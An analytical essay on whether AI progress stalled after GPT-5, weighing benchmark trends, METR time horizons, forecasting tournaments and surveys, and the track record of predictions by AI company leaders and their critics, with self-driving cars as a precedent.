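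The index also bears on Newport's history of the field, in which post-training was a second-best option. Epoch AI finds that the best models without built-in reasoning improved by six points a year and the best reasoning models by 14, so the turn to post-training coincided with progress more than twice as fast. The models without built-in reasoning didn't visibly falter either. OpenAI's last one, GPT-4.5, scored two points above their six-point-a-year trend in February 2025. These figures measure progress over time rather than per dollar, so pre-training may still have become much more expensive per point gained. They also can't be used to test Newport's complaint that the gains had become narrower, because benchmark scores come mostly from the kinds of tasks that post-training improves.

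### Why impressions and measurements came apart

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, most of the progress since GPT-4 had already appeared in earlier models. OpenAI alone had raised the record on Epoch AI's index with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1, o3 and o3-pro. The two o1 models raised it by nearly 13 points between September and December 2024, more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If OpenAI had held these improvements back and released them together, the launch would presumably have looked like GPT-4's in 2023. Using an earlier version of the data, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 about seven points ahead of GPT-3.5, which was a year older. GPT-5 was about three points ahead of o3.

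Critics also changed their baseline without noticing. Marcus's essay compares GPT-4 with GPT-3, a model nearly three years older, and then compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which was a month old. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* calls the claim that progress has stalled an example of "expectations shaping reality". LMArena's rankings give this view some independent support. *AISN 61*, an AI safety newsletter, reports that GPT-5 held first place for text on the site, where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

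The evidence about everyday requests is less direct. Removing the last few errors on easy questions makes little visible difference, and Epoch AI notes that o3 already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which earlier generations had struggled. In a rough calculation, curves drawn through METR's 50% and 80% horizons for each model predict that o3 would succeed on a five-minute task 93% of the time and GPT-5 94%. On a four-hour task, the predictions are 30% and 39%. Someone who only asked for five-minute tasks could hardly have told the two models apart. METR's tasks are mostly software, however, so the calculation shows how improvement could go unnoticed but doesn't show how much of the disappointment this caused.

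Routing probably mattered a great deal in the first days. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, but OpenAI says the fast model answers most questions. A person could therefore use "GPT-5" for a week and rarely get the system that researchers had measured. Epoch AI has no score for that fast model, but it scores the later GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and its fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant, at 143.6, a difference of about a year of progress. Users who reached their limits got smaller versions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 with unified reasoning system*. GPT-5 mini scores slightly below o3.

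Routing doesn't explain everything. An academic who replied to Newport's post tried the reasoning model on a problem from work and got confident nonsense with invented references, one of which named the person who had posed the question. The petition to bring back GPT-4o had little to do with ability. People wanted the model back because they liked it, even though it scores about 20 points below GPT-5 on the index.

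### The gloom of autumn 2025

People who follow AI closely also became more pessimistic, for better reasons than the launch. They had hoped that training models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make them better at other things. 80,000 Hours describes how this hope faded during 2025. The models became much better at mathematics and code, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline, because it removed one route to sudden, broad gains.

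Another worry was that more than two-thirds of the improvement from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think longer. Longer thinking costs money on every question, and companies could not keep multiplying it. The models also lacked continual learning, the ability to pick up skills and knowledge on the job as a new employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews were widely discussed in the industry that autumn, observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033.

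The worry about cost was the weakest of these, because the price of a given ability was falling fast. In late 2024 OpenAI spent $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, and a year later it matched the result for $11 per question. The worry about practical work had more support. In November METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, again on trend, but observed that agents able to solve hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic errors when organising a simple party.

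### Claude Opus 4.5 and Karpathy's reversal

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Over the following weeks, tens of thousands of programmers who used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that they could now hand over substantial projects. Some posted whole games and applications that the agent had built by working for 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt.

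Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known programmers in the field, called agents "slop" in October and expected it to take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," which Wiblin quotes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Karpathy described "some powerful alien tool" that had been handed around, and a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in his profession. This was a complete reversal about coding agents, but the later statement is only about programming and gives no dates, so we can't tell from it whether he still expected agents in general to take a decade.

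Nothing comparable happened on Epoch AI's index. Opus 4.5 scores 149.97, level with GPT-5 and more than four points below the trend line for that week. But the index averages over many fields, so it could easily fail to reflect a large gain in agentic coding, which companies had made their top priority.

The change may also have felt sudden because agents crossed a threshold of reliability. Wiblin thinks more data and computing power had gradually lowered the chance of a mistake at each step, until delegating a task took less time than doing it. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that errs on 2% of steps finishes 13% of such projects, and one that errs on 0.5% finishes 61%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these numbers only illustrate how a steady fall in errors can turn a nuisance into a useful tool within a few months. GPT-4 may have benefited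 from a similar effect in 2023. Obsolete's article describes GPT-4's predecessor as a proof of concept that was not good for much else.

### What became of the obstacles

As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning or world models (internal models of how things in the world behave). If so, they were not obstacles to the work programmers began delegating in December. A well-specified project that takes a day or two may not require an agent to learn over months.

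They could still be obstacles to more demanding work. Patel's interviews had been about AI that does significant jobs, and a programmer who delegates tasks to Opus 4.5 still chooses the tasks and judges the results. Skills also still failed to spread from checkable problems to other work after the mood changed. 80,000 Hours points out that if agents had become more autonomous, it was because Anthropic had trained them on that kind of task. This roughly fits Newport's account of post-training, though the result was far more useful than he expected.

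This distinction matters more for timelines than the change of mood does. People who had lengthened their timelines because coding agents didn't work lost that reason within two months. If they had done so because each new skill seemed to need its own training, they still had that reason, although the delay it implies is shorter if companies can train one skill after another as quickly as they did with coding. The episode also suggests some caution about arguments that little will happen until researchers find a missing ingredient. Such an argument needs to specify which tasks are impossible without that ingredient.

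The critics were right about reliability, which remained a weakness after the mood improved. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 80% time horizon rose only from 26 minutes to about 30. By July 2026 the best models could often complete software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, but Wiblin still thought that replacing a whole staff would require several more doublings of the time horizon. Giving an AI more attempts helps with tasks it sometimes completes, but not with the third of tasks near its time horizon that it never completes. A company that relied on the AI would still have to employ people for those.

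## What forecasters expected and what happened

People who judged GPT-5 in its first weeks compared it with whatever they had imagined. The forecast claim, that AI has progressed more slowly than independent forecasters expected, can be tested more firmly because forecasters record numerical predictions in advance and somebody checks them later. Most of the evidence comes from a 2022 tournament, a survey about 2025, and a panel that has answered questions since the summer of 2025. Participants in the tournament and on the panel mostly underestimated benchmark results, while those in the survey predicted them roughly correctly.

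### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for their written arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

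The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four of the AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
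| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely result proves little, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Four are stronger evidence that the forecasters were wrong, but how much stronger depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. If all four had a single cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The true figure is probably much nearer 2.3%, because all four results came from the rapid improvement of large language models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the forecasts closed. The four results therefore amount to roughly one large forecasting error about language models.

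The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So these forecasters did not underestimate every new technology.

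Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

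### A survey that was nearly right

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Its 421 respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through social media and the site's newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

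| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs in Python code) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

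On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code given to the AI, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. The final score comes from only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

The combined forecast on FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors offset each other when the forecasts were combined.

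Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts tended to stress how hard the benchmark was rather than extrapolate from past scores. Many also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because strong hacking skills would bring unwelcome scrutiny. They expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies were competing to do well on it. That reasoning seems sound, and Epoch AI's writer finds it slightly puzzling that the result wasn't closer to 90%.

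The respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and on the five benchmarks between 70% and 87% of these ranges did. Their forecasts outside the benchmarks were more mixed. They predicted about half the revenue that the AI companies actually earned, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

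### The panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including some of the most cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

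In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by June 2026, and Todd gives 94% as the best score by September.

These scores come from a corrected version of the test, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Scores were higher across the board on the new version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in the part of the test that the panel had forecast, which leaves 295. In the extreme case that no model could have got credit for any of these 128 problems before, a model that scores 94% today would have scored about 54% on the old version.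 That would still beat the 32% that Todd, a panel member, had forecast for the end of 2026, but it would fall short of the experts' 75% for 2030. The real effect was presumably smaller, since an error need not make a problem impossible, but the corrections do make the size of the experts' miss less certain.

LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming benchmark on which an OpenAI model reached the experts' forecast for 2030 soon after they made it, has a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. (Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15.) With so few problems, a couple of lucky solutions make a large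 difference. The forecasting question also counts the highest score ever reached, although the problems change over time, so an easy set can permanently raise the result.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median forecast and slightly below the other two.

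Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings. Over the eight months left in the year, that is one doubling about every seven months, which is METR's old trend. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six. METR had published evidence for the faster trend in January, so the experts had less excuse than they would have had a year earlier.

The experts' longer-term forecast was even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would be only 1.2 doublings in three to four years, so anyone who believed both numbers must have expected growth to slow drastically. Superforecasters expected the same milestone in 2028, so they predicted faster progress than the experts on this question.

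### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd's scorecard draws mostly on LEAP, and also on his own predictions. He made five formal forecasts on the panel and counts three as within his stated ranges. In the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected much slower progress than occurred. Of the rougher expectations he published in March 2025, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He adds that AI researchers were even further off about unsolved mathematical problems.

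Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Todd gives the outcome as 5.7%, but this may not mean that AI use grew faster than they expected. The panel's organisers had shown members an estimate of 2% for November 2024. The economists behind that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, according to Murphy and colleagues. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, AI's share of work grew by about 40% from that midpoint, while forecasters had expected it to double. They would then have started from too low a figure and overestimated the growth.

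The AI Digest survey is a bigger problem for Todd. Its median forecast was too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and close on the other two benchmarks. On FrontierMath, respondents who answered around the start of 2025 expected a score of 40% by the end of that year. When Todd joined LEAP in August, after several more months of progress, he expected 32% by the end of the following year.

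Some of the survey's best forecasters overestimated progress, the opposite of the error he describes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third and wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, each did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred.

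"Almost everyone" is therefore too strong, unless it leaves out a few hundred people who follow AI closely and worry about it. It's tempting to conclude that this group understands AI better, but they also had an easier task. They were looking one year ahead, and someone who slightly underestimates a growth rate will not be far off after a year. The tournament's participants had to look almost three years ahead. Nor did it help to expect human-level AI soon. Respondents who expected it by 2030 tended to make bolder forecasts for benchmarks than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. (They did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance.)

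The failures Todd lists are less independent than they seem. Experts, superforecasters, the public and Todd himself answered the same LEAP questions about the same few models, so the same events surprised all of them. Benchmark forecasters made perhaps two independent mistakes. In 2022 they did not foresee what language models would soon do, and in 2025 and 2026 many did not expect the faster trend to last.

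None of this rescues the complaint about underwhelming progress. Among all these benchmarks, the result fell below the median forecast only on SWE-bench Verified.

### Which questions people ask

An older tournament shows how much the choice of questions matters. In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus competed for prize money by answering them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto calculated the percentage of the forecast's probability that lay below the true value. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and for all the questions together they were.

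When Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could have been chance. Whether forecasters seem too cautious or too optimistic about AI therefore depends on which questions one looks at. Prieto doubts that all the non-benchmark questions were good measures of AI progress. One set, for example, tracked supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how people forecast today.

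Benchmarks favour fast progress in several ways. A record score can rise but never fall, companies train their models to do well on the best-known tests, and researchers have to pick tasks that they can specify and mark. Forecasters knew they were predicting benchmarks and could have allowed for this, so it doesn't excuse their errors. But their errors on benchmarks may not extend to other forecasts. An expert whose FrontierMath forecast was four years too late, for example, won't necessarily be four years too late in predicting when AI can run an office.

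In January 2026 Cotra tried to forecast a broader range of abilities. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. By mid-August, she reports in Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the year's mathematical olympiad, and could probably make a crude visual novel. She found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party, and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably completed only one, a publishable mathematics paper.

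She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. Her tally is less dramatic, since she had expected AI to complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by December, and by August it had completed about three easier tasks and one harder one. She also points out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

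### The errors that forecasters found in their own work

Cotra's forecast for the time horizon went wrong much faster. In January 2026 the record for the 50% horizon was about five hours, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. Within weeks METR had measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she retraces her reasoning. She had remembered the old trend as "two doublings a year", which gave 20 hours, and had added a little in case the recent trend was faster. She had also treated the five hours as a January figure, although the model came out in November. Her own calculations show how much depended on the choice of trend:

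| Assumption about growth from five hours | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 (doubling every 212 days) | 16 hours |
| Two doublings a year | 20 hours |
| Cotra's forecast in January | 24 hours |
| Trend since 2024 (doubling every 118 days) | 43 hours |
| Trend during 2025 only (doubling every 3.5 months) | 54 hours |

By early March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. On METR's new tasks, the best models had reached about 40 hours in November. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the trend since 2024 would have given her a good forecast and that she then overcorrected.

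Todd made the same mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth would continue, so he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new. With exponential growth, such a forecast can be much too low if the faster trend continues. Over 18 months, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by six, and a doubling time of four months multiplies it by 23. The midpoint, five and a half months, multiplies it by about ten, which is less than half the increase under the faster trend. A midpoint can still be the right forecast for someone who doesn't know which trend will hold, but the range around it should include both.

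Cotra forecast Epoch AI's index by extending its recent trend. She added a year's growth of 15.5 points to the record of 154, which gave 169 for the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and three and a half more months of growth at 15.5 points a year would bring the record to about 170. Cotra's forecasts, made on the same day, were nearly right where she relied on the recent trend and much too low where she mixed it with an older one.

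A forecaster can also put too much weight on the latest news. A writer at Epoch AI had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% was reasonable, partly because o3 had just made such a large jump. He had also reasoned that a model with graduate-level ability should solve three-quarters of the problems, since about a quarter were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. But these levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems are hard for AI, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument.

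### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether the people who best predicted the last few years also agreed about the coming decades. If they did, their long-term views would deserve extra weight. On average, experts gave the actual AI results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, and they were also much more worried about AI. Hadshar reports that the median expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

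However, when the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual forecasters, it found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the accuracy score also covers questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. Someone who was right about language models but wrong about carbon capture could get a middling score.

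Fully correcting superforecasters' view of how fast AI was moving would also have left most of the gap between their estimates of AI risk and those of experts. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, still below the 2% that experts gave without the assumption.

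The AI Digest survey had a similar result for dates. The AI Futures Project noted that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which "would naively indicate" that such AI was on track for 2030. The inference is naive because respondents with later dates had forecast the benchmarks just as well. People who expect the same scores next year can still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027 whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

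One of the tournament's open questions is a more direct test: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

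## The predictions of company leaders and of their critics

The forecasters on these panels had to give numbers. Company leaders mostly make predictions in interviews and blog posts, seldom with a probability and often with a "may", and journalists then shorten what they said. Scoring these predictions requires going back to the original words and deciding what would count as success, and that decision can affect the verdict more than anything AI did.

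### 90% of the code

The best-known example comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was asked about jobs on 10 March 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), shows that he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still specify what the software should do and make the main design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produced, and a photo caption said AI would be writing all code within a year, omitting the "may".

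In October 2025, about a month after the later deadline, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the prediction, charitably assuming that Amodei had meant Anthropic's own code. It estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If single-use scripts were included, the figure for the whole company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said "on many teams". Redwood objected more to the way he described the result than to the bold forecast.

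Redwood also estimated how wrong Amodei was, and its estimate implies a real but not huge miss. It interpreted his prediction as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. It guessed that its own forecast would have beaten his by slightly more than one bit. A bit is a factor of two in probability, so Redwood would have given the actual outcome a little over 70%.

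Redwood expected AI to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the prediction. In May 2026, 14 months after it, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the code not attributed to Claude includes some that other software generates automatically. Anthropic was therefore probably close to 90% by then, eight months after the prediction's later deadline.

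For code in general, the prediction failed by a wide margin. Ten months after Amodei made it, AI was writing 20 to 40% of the code at most other businesses, according to Fortune (2026). A study in Science, summarised by Fortune (2026), found that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because people use AI to produce a lot of code that is barely worth having.

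### Agents, engineers and interns

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more specific than Altman about how agents would join the workforce in 2025. Newport quotes him as expecting ChatGPT to begin "doing things in the real world for you" that year, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Products that attempted this appeared, but they were poor. In April 2026 Observer called the commercial rollout of agents lacklustre. The web browsers that OpenAI and Perplexity had built around agents struggled to find users, and OpenAI's trial checkout with Walmart disappointed. The same article described enormous leaps in coding and research. Altman was roughly right about programming, where people began handing over whole projects to agents at the end of 2025, but too early about most other office work.

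In May 2026 Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected far more jobs to have vanished by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong" (Small, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*). He had tried letting AI answer his messages but stopped because he did not want to give up dealing with people, whatever the quality of the replies, according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. If that preference explains why more jobs haven't vanished, he misjudged AI's impact rather than its capability.

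Two of his other statements look more accurate. In February 2025 Altman (2025) described a future software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, with a lot of supervision and some surprising weaknesses. That is a fair description of the agents of late 2026, but he wrote only that agents would "eventually" manage this, so he did not predict the timing. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and systems did so in mathematics that year.

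At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a new prediction about programming. According to the Forum's transcript, he said "I don't know" and then that AI might be six to 12 months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". That window runs to January 2027, so the prediction is still open, though its many qualifications would make it hard to prove wrong in any case. It has arguably come true at Anthropic if "most" means typing the code, but the company's own evidence is against it if "end to end" means from the idea to the finished product. Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent and found that they made 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work but about 70% of those about what to do and what counts as done. In its June report, Anthropic also describes people's review of Claude's code as a new bottleneck.

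OpenAI set itself firmer targets. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that the company expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, and defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

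By that definition OpenAI was on time, but it chose the definition and did the measuring. Its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The rate of human intervention is more telling. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention by a person, although human interns also need help.

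The 2028 target could lead to a bigger argument over whether it has been met. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes one that sets its own research questions. An AI could easily meet the first description and not the second, so OpenAI would do well to define what counts as success before the deadline.

Elon Musk has given the boldest dates. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. AI had by then beaten most people at many kinds of problem, and it has since advanced much further in mathematics, but neither makes it smarter than the smartest human. The best models still failed Epoch AI's office tasks.

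### How late is late?

Under Todd's rule, a leader's prediction of six months means six to 18 months. Four of the predictions above have a clear enough deadline and outcome to test the rule. All times are counted from the date of the prediction.

| Prediction | Promised within | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei, March 2025) | 3 to 6 months | At Anthropic: about 14 months | Everywhere: not after 10 months |
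| Agents join the workforce (Altman, January 2025) | 12 months | In programming: about 11 months | In most office work: not after 15 months |
| AI has novel insights (Altman, June 2025) | 18 months | In mathematics: under 18 months | In science generally: unclear |
| AI research intern (OpenAI, October 2025) | 11 months | By OpenAI's definition: 10 months | Without frequent help: not after 10 months |

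On the generous readings, the rule works well. Three of the four predictions came true on time, and the 90% took a little over twice as long as the later of Amodei's two deadlines. On the strict readings, the rule understates the delays, or at least nobody can yet say how long they will be. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September. It counted one as correct (a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad) and four as missed, including Amodei's 90%, Altman's agents and an end-of-2025 version of Musk's forecast. The site collects the most publicized predictions, which are presumably less accurate than average. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, so its tally and Todd's rule can both be right.

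Four predictions are a small sample, and Todd's rule has a further problem when people apply it to AGI. Taking six to 18 months instead of six could mean up to a year of delay, or it could mean up to three times as long. For a six-month promise the two are the same. For a four-year promise they are very different. In the March 2025 interview, Amodei also said he was 70 or 80% confident that in two, three or "maybe four" years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. If leaders are up to a year late, that means some time between 2027 and 2030. If things take up to three times as long as they say, the range runs to 2037. The short-term record cannot tell us which version to use. (Amodei's own dates vary too. The moderator at Davos reminded him that he had said 2026 or 2027 a year earlier, and he replied that this would not turn out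 to be far off.)

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a technology that arrived far later than predicted. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Ford announced that year that it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing services by 2021. In 2019 Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of these predictions came true. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in part of Austin, with a handful of cars and an employee in each passenger seat. General Motors spent billions of dollars on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024.

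Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did much better. It opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, within the period the industry had promised. By 2026 it carried paying passengers in several American cities. But it expands city by city, and Newport calls the process of mapping each one incredibly slow and costly. Observer says Waymo reportedly pays delivery drivers to close doors that passengers leave open.

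Predictions about driverless cars also have a generous reading and a strict one. Cars that drive themselves in some places, with nobody at the wheel, arrived about when people said they would, but cars that can do so nearly anywhere, which is what most people thought they had been promised, have not. Forecasters could learn very little from the first success about how long the rest would take. Treating 90% of Anthropic's code as nearly the same as 90% of all code is a similar mistake.

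Whether self-driving cars are a good precedent for other kinds of AI depends on why they were delayed. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers. The cars also have to handle rare situations that hardly appear in any test, and the company needs vehicles, depots and permission from regulators. A coding agent that makes a mistake can usually run the tests and try again, and a company can copy it to a million customers overnight. The precedent is therefore a good reason to expect long delays where errors are serious and hard to undo, as in medicine or running machinery, but a weaker reason to expect them in programming or AI research, where Amodei and Altman expect the decisive progress.

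It is also only one precedent, and people remember it because it was late. AI progress in mathematics came earlier than predicted, so choosing that example would lead to the opposite conclusion.

### The critics' record

Sceptics' predictions are harder to score, because many of the strongest have no date. Marcus told Newport that the technology behind today's agents would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised. A success could refute that, but no number of failures could confirm it, and the same is true of his view that scaling alone will not lead to AGI. Newport wrote in January 2026 that nobody knows how to build the promised digital employees, which is a claim about the present, and said that he had had "enough of the predictions". When he later asked some small businesses how they were using AI, he found that they mostly had it write quick, rough tools to simplify parts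 of their work. He concluded that AI did not seem to be hollowing out the workforce so far, which is a careful claim but also one that nothing that happens next year can show was wrong.

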